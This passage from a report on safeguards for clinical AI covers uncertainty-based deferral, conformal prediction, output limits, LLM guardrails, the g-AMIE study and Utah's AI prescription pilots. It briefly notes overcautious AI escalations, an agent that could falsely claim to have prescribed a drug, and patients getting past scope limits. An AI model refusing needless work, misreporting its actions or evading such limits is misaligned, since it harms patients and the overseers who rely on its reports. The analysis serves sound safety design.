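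Rejection rates also differ between patient groups. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 53,998 patients in a programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Images were ungradable for 6.8% of patients under 50 and 31.8% of those aged 70 and over. A clinic that reports only its overall rejection rate would miss this difference.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study across Thailand's national programme, regional specialists also read every image as a safety mechanism. The system referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients, for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images are rejected for quality, so a clinic that planned for the lower figure could face almost five times as many rejections as expected. Google's team considered letting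 nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect pictures. Better conditions for taking the photographs would also help, without loosening the threshold.

### Unfamiliar cases

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the data the developers used to build the model. One method measures how far a case lies from the centre of those data, allowing for the way measurements vary together. For two measurements x and y, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, and a correlation r between them, the squared distance is

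D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

If systolic pressure (the peak with each heartbeat) and mean arterial pressure have a correlation of 0.8, a patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance, D², of 4.4. A patient who is two above on systolic pressure and two below on mean pressure has a D² of 40. The individual readings are equally unusual in both patients, but the second combination hardly ever occurs and suggests a faulty measurement. For images, developers can apply the same calculation to the numbers that a neural network computes internally.

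Developers might set the alarm to flag the most distant 1% of ordinary cases. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 1% as long as the patient population stays the same. Developers still can't know what share of unsuitable cases the alarm will catch, because nobody can collect examples of every such case in advance. The alarm would also miss the badly placed sensor, because the sensor lowers both pressures together.

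An unfamiliar case can still be easy to read. An X-ray may look strange because of a pacemaker and still show an obvious fracture. A model can also miss a faint tumour in an image that resembles thousands it has processed before. To flag ordinary-looking cases like this, the system has to rely on some measure of its own certainty.

### Confidence and calibration

Most diagnostic models produce a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the disease is. The score is calibrated if it matches the share of patients who have the disease, so that nine in ten patients who score 0.9 have it. Deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center points out in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). For example, if 200 patients score 0.9 and only 150 of them have the disease, the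 score should have been 0.75.

Developers can correct this using a separate set of cases with known answers. A common correction, temperature scaling, pulls every score towards the middle by the same rule, so in a yes-or-no task it does not change which cases are least certain. It helps a clinician who reads the score as a probability, but not a hospital that hands over the least certain fifth of its cases.

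Confidence scores can help decide which cases to hand over only if they separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration does not guarantee that. For example, a model that is right in 92% of cases and reports 92% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no basis for choosing which cases to hand over.

### Answering only the more certain cases

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its certainty passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and 50 of them are in the 200 cases where it is least certain. If it declines to answer those 200, coverage falls to 80%, and the error rate among the cases it answers is 3.75%, compared with 8% when it answers every case.

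| Cases passed to staff | Cases answered | Errors among the answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 200 | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| 400 | 600 | 18 | 3% |

Handing over the 200 least certain cases cuts the error rate by more than half. A random selection of 200 cases would have contained about 16 errors, and the rate would have stayed at 8%. The next 200 least certain cases contain only 12 errors, so handing them over too would double the staff's work for a much smaller reduction in errors.

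The model gave high confidence scores to the 30 wrong answers that remain after the first hand-over, and a stricter threshold removes them only slowly.

The error rate among answered cases also doesn't count the 200 patients who went to staff. The model would have been wrong on 50 of them, or 25%. If clinicians get 20 wrong, the hospital makes 50 errors in total, compared with 80 if the model had answered every case. If the cases are hard for clinicians too and they get 60 wrong, the total rises to 90, which is worse than letting the model answer everything.

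### Conformal prediction

Choosing a threshold by trial and error gives no assurance about the next patient. Split conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, whatever the model. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, it works like this:

1. Set aside 99 cases that played no part in training and whose true diagnoses are known.
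2. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A large result means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest result as the cut-off. (If the product is not a whole number, round it up.)
5. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis and keep every diagnosis whose result is no larger than the cut-off.

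If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. A chest X-ray with pneumonia at 0.55, heart failure at 0.35 and no disease at 0.10 gives a set containing pneumonia and heart failure. A hospital could let the system answer when the set contains one diagnosis and call a clinician when it contains several or none.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's result for her true diagnosis among the results of the 99 calibration patients. If nothing distinguishes her from those patients, her result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% probability of falling within the first 90 places, in which case the set includes her true diagnosis. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means this 90%, the share of sets that contain the true answer, not the share of cases that the system answers.

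The assumption behind the count is exchangeability: shuffling the new patient among the calibration patients would make no difference to the probabilities. A new scanner can break it, and so can a move to a hospital with sicker patients. The method then still produces sets, but the 90% no longer holds and nothing in the procedure raises an alarm. (Shifts that develop during use are a matter for monitoring.)

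Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average, in several ways that matter to a hospital.

Coverage is an average over all patients. Suppose the system's prediction sets contain the right answer for 828 of 900 patients under 70 and for 72 of 100 older patients. Coverage is then 90% overall but 72% in the older group. Separate cut-offs for each group solve this if each group has enough calibration cases, but the small groups that most need their own cut-offs are the least likely to have enough.

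The 90% coverage guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With only 99 cases, an unlucky calibration set can give a cut-off whose long-run coverage is closer to 83% than 90%.

A guarantee that 90% of all sets include the right diagnosis may not hold for the cases that the system answers alone. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, and the larger sets nearly always include the right one. Then almost all of the 100 misses that the guarantee allows are among those 700, and the error rate in answered cases is about 14%. A hospital that wants to limit this rate has to measure it directly.

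### Learning when to defer

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) point out that selective prediction ignores how accurate the clinician would be on the cases the model leaves. Their system, CoDoC, takes the clinician's accuracy into account. It is an add-on that leaves the existing diagnostic model unchanged, so hospitals can use it with products they cannot legally or technically alter. The preprint was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

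For each past case, CoDoC learns from the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the truth as established by, for example, a biopsy (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It never uses the image. For every value of the score, it estimates whether the model or the clinician does better.

In breast screening, a score z below the model's cut-off means that the model would send the woman home. Passing her to a clinician may catch a cancer or may cause a false alarm. CoDoC weighs the two with a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets the importance of sensitivity (the share of cancers found) relative to specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). It defers when

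λ × f₁(z) × s(z) > (1 − λ) × f₀(z) × r(z)

Here f₁(z) and f₀(z) measure how common the score is among women with and without cancer, and s(z) and r(z) are the shares of those women whom the clinician would recall. Above the cut-off, the model would recall the woman, so deferring to the clinician may spare a healthy woman a recall or miss a cancer. In practice, CoDoC usually accepts very low and very high scores and defers those in between.

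Cancer is rare in screening, so past data may contain only a handful of cancers near any given score, and many different deferral thresholds fit the data equally well. Dvijotham and colleagues address this by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores. Their method did better than a direct search for the best thresholds when there were few tuning cases, and performed nearly the same when there were many.

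The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In England, two people read each mammogram, and a third may arbitrate.

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
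| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The version that defers to two readers and favours specificity is the most convincing, because it does slightly better than ordinary double reading on both measures and reduces human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth, which is still substantial.

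Their claim for the single-reader version is weaker. They describe it as more accurate than double reading, while requiring 15% of one reader's workload. It clears more healthy women, but its sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, so it misses about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The statistical test for "no worse" allowed a margin of 5 points, or about 20 cancers. A screening programme might reasonably want a narrower margin.

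A second test of CoDoC used mammograms from New York and a different manufacturer's AI. CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% for a single reader to 90.9% and halved the radiologists' reading workload. Sensitivity was the same as the radiologists', but only about 30 women in that test set had cancer.

Sometimes deferring cases to a clinician does not improve on the AI alone. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. It improved the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5 points but did not improve the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule would have helped those two, the team allowed CoDoC up to ten deferral regions and trained it on the test cases, which a fair evaluation would not allow. Even then it hardly beat the AI alone. The two systems' confidence scores gave almost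 no indication of where a radiologist would do better. A hospital can run the same test on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

The rule also needs local tuning. The AI in the English test was trained on British and American mammograms, but its accuracy fell on women from a new American population. CoDoC still did better there than either the AI or the single reader, but only after the team had tuned it on other women from the same population.

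Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical because all of it used historical records. The radiologists in those records were reading ordinary lists of mostly normal mammograms. In a real deferral system, they would know that the software had already removed the clear cases from their list. They might read more carefully or tire sooner, and researchers cannot tell which from historical records.

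### Mammography results from 2025 and 2026

Verboom's team tested a simpler rule, in which two radiologists read the examinations the AI was uncertain about and the AI alone decided the rest. The AI gave each examination a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of uncertainty. The team used 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018, choosing thresholds on half of them and testing those thresholds on the other half.

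The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations. Recalls were 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 with ordinary double reading, and detected cancers were 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The certainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. The area under the curve was 0.96 for examinations the AI was certain about and 0.87 for the rest. This measures how well a model ranks patients with disease above those without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

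RSNA shows three cancers that illustrate the rule. The AI gave two of them probability scores of 40 and 44, too low for a recall, but it was uncertain, so radiologists would have seen the images. The third, an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, scored 30 with an uncertainty low enough to count as certain, so the hybrid system would not have recalled her. The first radiologist had also found nothing, and she was recalled only after a second reading and arbitration. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the hybrid rule would have missed.

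Like the CoDoC study, this one used old examinations, and Verboom would like a prospective trial. The rule would let the AI make 19% of recall decisions without a radiologist, but she notes that most women prefer to have at least one radiologist read their mammogram.

Radiologists can also hand over the cases they mark as uncertain for the AI to decide. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, with four junior radiologists in Iran who each read 300 cases. In a variant that took the more severe of the two opinions, sensitivity rose from 54.8% without AI to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%.

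These gains are large, but the hand-over may not account for all of them, because the radiologists had also seen the AI's output and could revise their scores. One case in five was cancer, far more than in screening. The study also left out cases that expert radiologists had originally rated "probably benign", which are the ambiguous cases where a rule about uncertainty would most need testing.

### Abstention by medical language models

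A language model has no single number equivalent to the confidence score that an image classifier gives for each case. It gives a probability for each fragment of text, and a fluent reply can contain four correct statements and a dangerous one.

One workaround is to put the same question to the model several times and compare what the answers mean. If a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, and seven of ten replies are no and three are yes, the software can withhold them all and call a pharmacist. But if all ten replies agree on the same mistake, the software lets it through, so this check does not catch confident errors.

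Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. Like a dosing model's learned caution, this refusal comes from the model itself, not from an external control.

Missing information is also harder to detect in a conversation than on a form. Software can detect that the weight field on a dosing form is empty, but a conversation has no fields to check. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but with less than 35% accuracy when people presented the scenarios in conversation. Those figures measure accuracy, not whether the chatbots declined to answer when they should have. If a patient forgets to mention her blood thinner, a chatbot can confidently give an answer that is dangerous for her, and comparing repeated answers would not reveal the problem because they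 may all omit the drug.

A fair test of abstention would count needless refusals as well as unsafe answers, because a model that refuses every question gives no unsafe answers but sends every patient back to the telephone queue.

### Queues and false reassurance

Deferring a case works only if somebody is free to take it. If a hospital defers 200 cases a day and its staff can read 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 20 working days, 1,000 patients are waiting and a new case takes almost seven working days to reach a reader, which is no safer than a wrong answer for a patient with a suspected stroke.

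Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of these patients every year. If one in five of those screened had needed a specialist because of a poor photograph, each specialist would have had 2,700 extra appointments a year. In Britain, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a 30% shortage of clinical radiologists, forecast to reach 40% by 2028. Deferral eases such a shortage where people already read every case, as in the Dutch study, but worsens it where the AI was meant to provide a new service.

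A manager with a growing queue may be tempted to loosen the threshold until the staff can handle the queue. CoDoC allows for this with an adjustable penalty on deferrals. The penalty is reasonable if someone recalculates the resulting error rate and accepts it. Otherwise, the staff shortage leads to more confident errors, which nobody sees because those cases no longer reach a clinician.

Clinicians may also take an answer as a sign that the case is safe. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini describe doctors' reliance on AI second opinions as often miscalibrated, and over-reliance is one form of this. A visible deferral system could encourage over-reliance, because a doctor who knows that the software hands over difficult cases may assume that the rest are easy. In the invented example, the system answered 800 cases and got 30 wrong, or about one in 27.

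The AI's certainty also doesn't mean that a patient is healthy. In the Dutch study, cancer was about as common among the examinations that the AI was certain about (9.8 per 1,000) as among the others (8.6 per 1,000). An answer can also be right and still leave out the patient's main problem. The tuberculosis systems look for signs of tuberculosis, while a radiologist who reads the same X-ray may notice other diseases. If the software confidently rules out tuberculosis in a patient with a lung tumour, all four checks may have worked, but someone still needs to look at her X-ray.

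## Limiting what the system can recommend or do

The system can give a harmful answer even when a case passes every check on its data and on the model's certainty. An output limit blocks, caps or changes such an answer before it reaches the patient.

### Six kinds of output limit

The rules in this part are illustrations with invented thresholds.

A plausibility check tests an output against facts that any sensible output would fit. For the vasopressor system, one such rule is to withhold any increase in noradrenaline while mean arterial pressure is above 85, unless a doctor has set a higher target. The software can apply this rule without knowing the right dose. Kieseberg and colleagues point out that industry already uses similar checks to catch faulty sensor readings. But if the pressure sensor is mounted too high and falsely reads 50, a large increase will pass the check.

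Dose caps may be soft or hard. A system might ask for a second confirmation above a soft cap of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and refuse any dose above a hard cap of 1.5. The soft cap gives clinicians a chance to notice a slip, and the hard cap also stops those who confirm without reading. Many hospital infusion pumps already have both kinds. A hard cap suits doses that no patient could need, such as the result of a misplaced decimal point.

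A rate-of-change limit restricts how fast the dose can change. For example, a rule might require a clinician to confirm any single increase of more than 0.05. But a model could raise the rate by exactly 0.05 every five minutes without breaking this rule, taking the pump from 0.1 to 0.7 in an hour. A better rule would require confirmation for any rate more than 0.05 above the last one a clinician confirmed.

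A second, simpler model can check the first. For example, if the two recommended doses differ by more than 0.1, the system could leave the pump alone and call the nurse. The second model can use less data or simpler features because it only has to be accurate enough to set boundaries. However, a disagreement does not show which model is wrong, and many of the alarms may be for complicated patients whom only the main model can handle.

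Fixed rules, which Kieseberg and colleagues call "divine rules", can overrule the model. For example, if a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, a rule could warn the prescriber and remove penicillins from the recommendation, however strongly the model recommended them.

Finally, a monitor can switch control from a complex system to a simple one, a design called a Simplex architecture. The complex controller runs the pump while the patient stays within safe limits, and the simple one has so few rules that engineers can verify how it behaves. The switch has to happen early enough for the patient to recover. If mean arterial pressure is falling by 2 mmHg a minute and a new dose takes five minutes to work, the pressure will drop another 10 mmHg after the switch. To keep it from falling below 55 mmHg, the monitor therefore has to switch control by the time it reaches 65.

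### Limits trained into a model and limits outside it

Developers can also train a model to stay within limits, as both vasopressor studies did, but both retrained models still broke their limits in some cases. A short program that checked each model's recommendations against the same limits could have blocked every violation.

An external limit can guarantee that no output breaks the rule as written, if the software works and has correct data. Training only makes violations less likely. Kieseberg and colleagues, who propose training models on "non-goals" (results to avoid), question whether such goals stay stable when a model keeps learning. A trained limit may therefore weaken over time without anyone editing it.

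Training has one advantage over an external cap, which is that the model can learn to adjust the rest of the treatment plan to fit the limit. If the model recommends a high vasopressor dose with no fluid, and a cap cuts that dose to a quarter, the patient gets little vasopressor and no fluid. A model that has learned the limit could recommend more fluid instead. The two methods therefore work well together, but a manufacturer that has to show that a limit holds should rely on the external cap.

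External limits usually fail for ordinary reasons. A filter set up for micrograms receives a dose in milligrams, a software update lets commands reach the pump without passing through the filter, or staff switch the filter off after a week of false alarms. Engineers can test for most of these failures in advance, but they have no comparable way to test every input that might make a neural network act against its training.

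### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes have used closed-loop insulin pumps at home for almost a decade. A glucose sensor under the skin guides the pump. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious, and too little over many hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

The first safeguard is to check the sensor. For example, if glucose appears to change by more than 3 mmol/L in five minutes, the system could ignore the reading and prompt the person to do a finger-prick test. Sleeping on the sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and cause a falsely low reading, which may develop too gradually to trigger this rule. The pump then withholds insulin that the person needs, which usually does little harm if it is brief. A falsely high reading is more dangerous because the system responds with extra insulin.

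Delivery caps limit that harm. Control-IQ, a widely used system from the American company Tandem, gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, set at 60% of the calculated amount and never more than 6 units. The 6-unit cap would not protect everyone. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 2 mmol/L, 6 unnecessary units would lower it by 12, which is further than most people's glucose can safely fall. For that person, the reduced dose and the hour's wait matter more, because they allow time for later readings to reveal the mistake.

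Pumps can also suspend delivery when glucose is low. An early example, Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, reached the American market in 2013 and could stop insulin for up to two hours. But insulin already under the skin keeps working for several hours, so a pump that stops only once glucose is low acts late. Control-IQ stops its background delivery when it predicts a reading below 3.9 mmol/L within 30 minutes. Even then the person may need sugar, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

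If the sensor signal disappears, Control-IQ returns after about 20 minutes to the background insulin rate programmed for that person. This is safer than continuing at the last automatic rate, which may have been set for high glucose after a meal and could be far too high two hours later. The preset rate can also be wrong, because someone who has lost 15 kilograms while the automation was adjusting her insulin may not have updated a setting she rarely uses.

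This return to a preset rate is an example of a fallback mode, the defined condition that a device enters when it can no longer run its control loop properly. The term comes from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, which include these pumps. The standard dates from 2007 and was amended in 2013 and 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also covers fallback modes in its non-binding guidance for manufacturers of these devices, which it finalised in September 2023 after a 2019 draft.

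Designers need to decide for each device what triggers the fallback, what the device delivers meanwhile, who gets the alarm, and how automatic control resumes. An insulin pump can resume automatic control by itself when readings return, but a vasopressor pump that has fallen back to the last rate a clinician confirmed should probably wait for a nurse.

### Guardrails for language models

Software can check a dose against a cap by comparing two numbers, but filtering a chatbot's replies depends on what they mean. Suppose a rule requires any reply that tells a patient to stop a medicine to be held and sent to a pharmacist. A list of forbidden phrases will catch "stop taking your tablets" but miss "you could probably manage without the evening one". Developers therefore often use a second language model as the filter. It is better at recognising paraphrases, but it can also misjudge a reply.

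Restricted scope avoids some of this difficulty by limiting the subjects the system handles. For example, the system might answer questions about preparing for a colonoscopy and pass everything else to the clinic. The strength of this limit depends on how developers implement it. A persistent patient may get around a limit written into the model's instructions, but has far less room to do so if the software offers only a fixed menu of topics.

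Tool permissions matter once a model can act as well as write. Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025), in *From chat to act*, describe AI agents for rheumatology that combine a language model with tools such as databases and booking systems. In one of their examples, an agent receives a patient with suspected giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. It retrieves a blood test, checks the record for reasons to avoid steroids, and reserves an ultrasound slot, all without a person. A hospital could give it this rule: "The agent may read results and reserve scans. It has no access to prescribing." If the model then writes that it has prescribed prednisolone, the sentence is false and no prescription exists. (Somebody still has to make sure that the patient doesn't believe it.)

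The last control is human approval before the system acts. According to Madrid-García and colleagues, designers can adjust human approval of critical actions to the risk of the task. For the arteritis patient, the rule might be: "The agent may draft a steroid prescription, but the pharmacy system accepts it only with a doctor's signature." The doctor could still sign without noticing a mistake.

### g-AMIE: no advice until a physician has reviewed the case

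In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) built and tested g-AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and history but must not give individual medical advice. They define such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation on treatment, tests or referral, that is specific to the patient. One part of the system conducts the conversation. A second, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it and can revise it up to three times. A third writes a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and a plan, which a primary care physician can edit, approve or replace with a follow-up consultation.

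In the study, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of ten nurse practitioners or ten physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

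| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Patient messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The restriction mostly held. Raters found some advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 consultations, but none that was definitely individual medical advice. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. Only one person rated each consultation. When three people labelled earlier conversations, they agreed on just 80% of the turns, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the filter's performance.

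Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. That comparison comes from an earlier study, so it is only a rough guide. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were wordier.

The evidence that the review improved the advice is much weaker. Vedadi and colleagues report that physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios (four cases) and worsened them in 21.7% (13 cases). Raters approved of the reviewing physician's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. The reviewers did correct invented or misreported details, which matter in a medical record, but they complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

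The comparison with clinicians was not quite fair either. Physicians learn to diagnose while they take a history, and nobody had trained those in the study to hold back their conclusions in a text chat. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. The results show that a chatbot can take a useful history while leaving the advice to a physician, at least with actors, but not that a physician's approval makes the advice safer.

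### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing similar limits with real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for companies that want to test AI products, has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

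Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Doctronic also excluded injectable drugs, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds drugs for attention deficit disorder and pain management to the exclusions. The pain management exclusion evidently refers to stronger painkillers, because ibuprofen and celecoxib are on the permitted list.

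That list has about 190 drugs. Many are routine, such as statins, blood pressure tablets and contraceptives. Others need more care, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Flecainide can be dangerous for someone who has had a heart attack. A patient who has had one since her last prescription can still request flecainide because it is on the list, so her safety depends on whether the AI asks the right question and how she answers.

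A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an American network for prescription data, and escalates the case to a physician if the dose or schedule has changed. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It must also escalate complex cases and conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician.

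A newer pilot from a company called Nolla Health, which prescribes eight acne creams and gels, also reduces physician review in stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

| Physician review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
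| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be stricter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than reviewing every case.

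Reviewing prescription renewals before they are issued can stop a dangerous one from reaching the patient. Later review can only limit the harm, because the patient may already have taken the tablets. Checking only a sample gives even less protection. If five of 1,000 monthly renewals were dangerous and physicians checked a random 10%, they would miss all five more than half the time.

The first five months of results cover only the first stage. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals and escalated 28. The reviewing physician agreed with 66 of the 72 and wanted more information for the other six. Physicians considered 19 of the 28 escalations appropriate and nine overly cautious.

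Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first or a second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure overstates how well the system performed. The second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the approval rate, and there is no sign that anyone re-examined the 91% that the first had approved. The reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not know about a heart attack that the patient never mentioned. They also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

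About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. Hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

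In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the pilot only after the launch, and it argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers the objection for the first stage but not for the later stages, which are the purpose of the pilot.

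In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require access to the patient's health record, which could reveal a heart attack that the patient had left out. The state has also set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. For the Nolla pilot, a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, an independent expert who finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list.

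### When limits block correct care

The nine overly cautious escalations in every 100 requests are a drawback of Utah's limits. Most of those patients face a delay, which matters to someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets. The state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, which is reasonable while a physician is available to take the case.

Other limits repeatedly affect the same people. A person who needs unusually large insulin doses will keep reaching a cap on correction doses that most users never reach. Many people whose records list a penicillin allergy test negative for it, so a fixed rule can deny them the best antibiotic for years. A hospital can let a clinician set a separate limit for such a patient, with a reason and an expiry date, or correct the record, so that staff don't have to confirm an exception each time.

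g-AMIE's restriction raises a more urgent problem. Taken literally, the ban on individual recommendations would prevent the chatbot from telling a patient with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance. Advice that arrives after a physician's review may come too late for her. A safer design would have a separate emergency rule that displays a fixed message and alerts staff immediately, and the guardrail would not be able to remove it.

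### When the filter shares the model's blind spots

A second check helps much less if it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose a model makes 200 dangerous recommendations in 10,000 and a filter misses one error in ten. If the filter's failures are unrelated to the model's, 20 dangerous recommendations get through. But if half of the errors come from a cause that also makes the filter fail, such as a bad pressure reading that both use, all 100 of those get through, plus ten of the others, for a total of 110.

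g-AMIE's dialogue and guardrail agents both run on the same underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. If that model does not recognise a sentence as medical advice when it writes it, it may not recognise it when it checks it. Doctronic's safety plan includes a language model that reviews every patient interaction, and the same concern applies if that model resembles the one it checks. Using a model from another company would help, but two companies may have trained their models on much the same text.

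Even a completely different model cannot detect a fact that is missing from its input. In Utah, physicians could look for such gaps by calling a small sample of patients whose renewals the AI had approved and retaking their medical histories.

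## Overriding, stopping and taking over from the system

When a harmful recommendation gets past the output limits, staff have to reject it, pause the system for that patient or switch it off for everyone. An intensive care unit that uses the vasopressor system might arrange these actions as follows.

| | Reject one dose | Pause for one patient | Switch off for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The patient's nurse or doctor | Any nurse or doctor at the bedside | The senior doctor or charge nurse on duty |
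| Time available | Until the pump changes its rate | A few minutes | Minutes if the fault is already harming patients, otherwise hours |
| Information needed | Current and recommended dose, blood pressure, sensor status | Whether the fault is likely to recur in this patient | Whether the fault affects other patients, and whether staff can cope without the system |
| Fallback | The last confirmed dose | The last confirmed dose, which the nurse then adjusts by hand | Manual adjustment at every bed |

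Rejecting a dose leaves the system running. If the pressure sensor is still hanging too high on its pole, the system will recommend a similar dose a few minutes later, and the nurse will have to reject it again. The software could pause after a second rejection within an hour and stay paused until someone has checked the sensor.

Switching the system off for everyone creates work. Suppose 12 patients are on AI-controlled pumps and adjusting each one by hand takes five minutes an hour. That adds up to 60 minutes of work every hour, which is one nurse's entire time. At three in the morning the unit may not have a spare nurse, so the charge nurse needs to know beforehand whom to call, and which patients to move to manual care first. (A hospital that withdraws a system because its accuracy has drifted over several months has more time to arrange this.)

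Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary pause creates some extra work but restarting too early can repeat the harm. A hospital unit could let any nurse pause the system but require a doctor to confirm that someone has found the cause of the problem before the system restarts.

### Taking over in time

A handover to manual control protects the patient only if

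detection time + decision time + takeover time < time to harm

Detection time runs from the start of the failure until somebody knows about it. Decision time is how long that person needs to choose a response. Takeover time lasts until the response has worked, including the minutes a drug takes to wear off.

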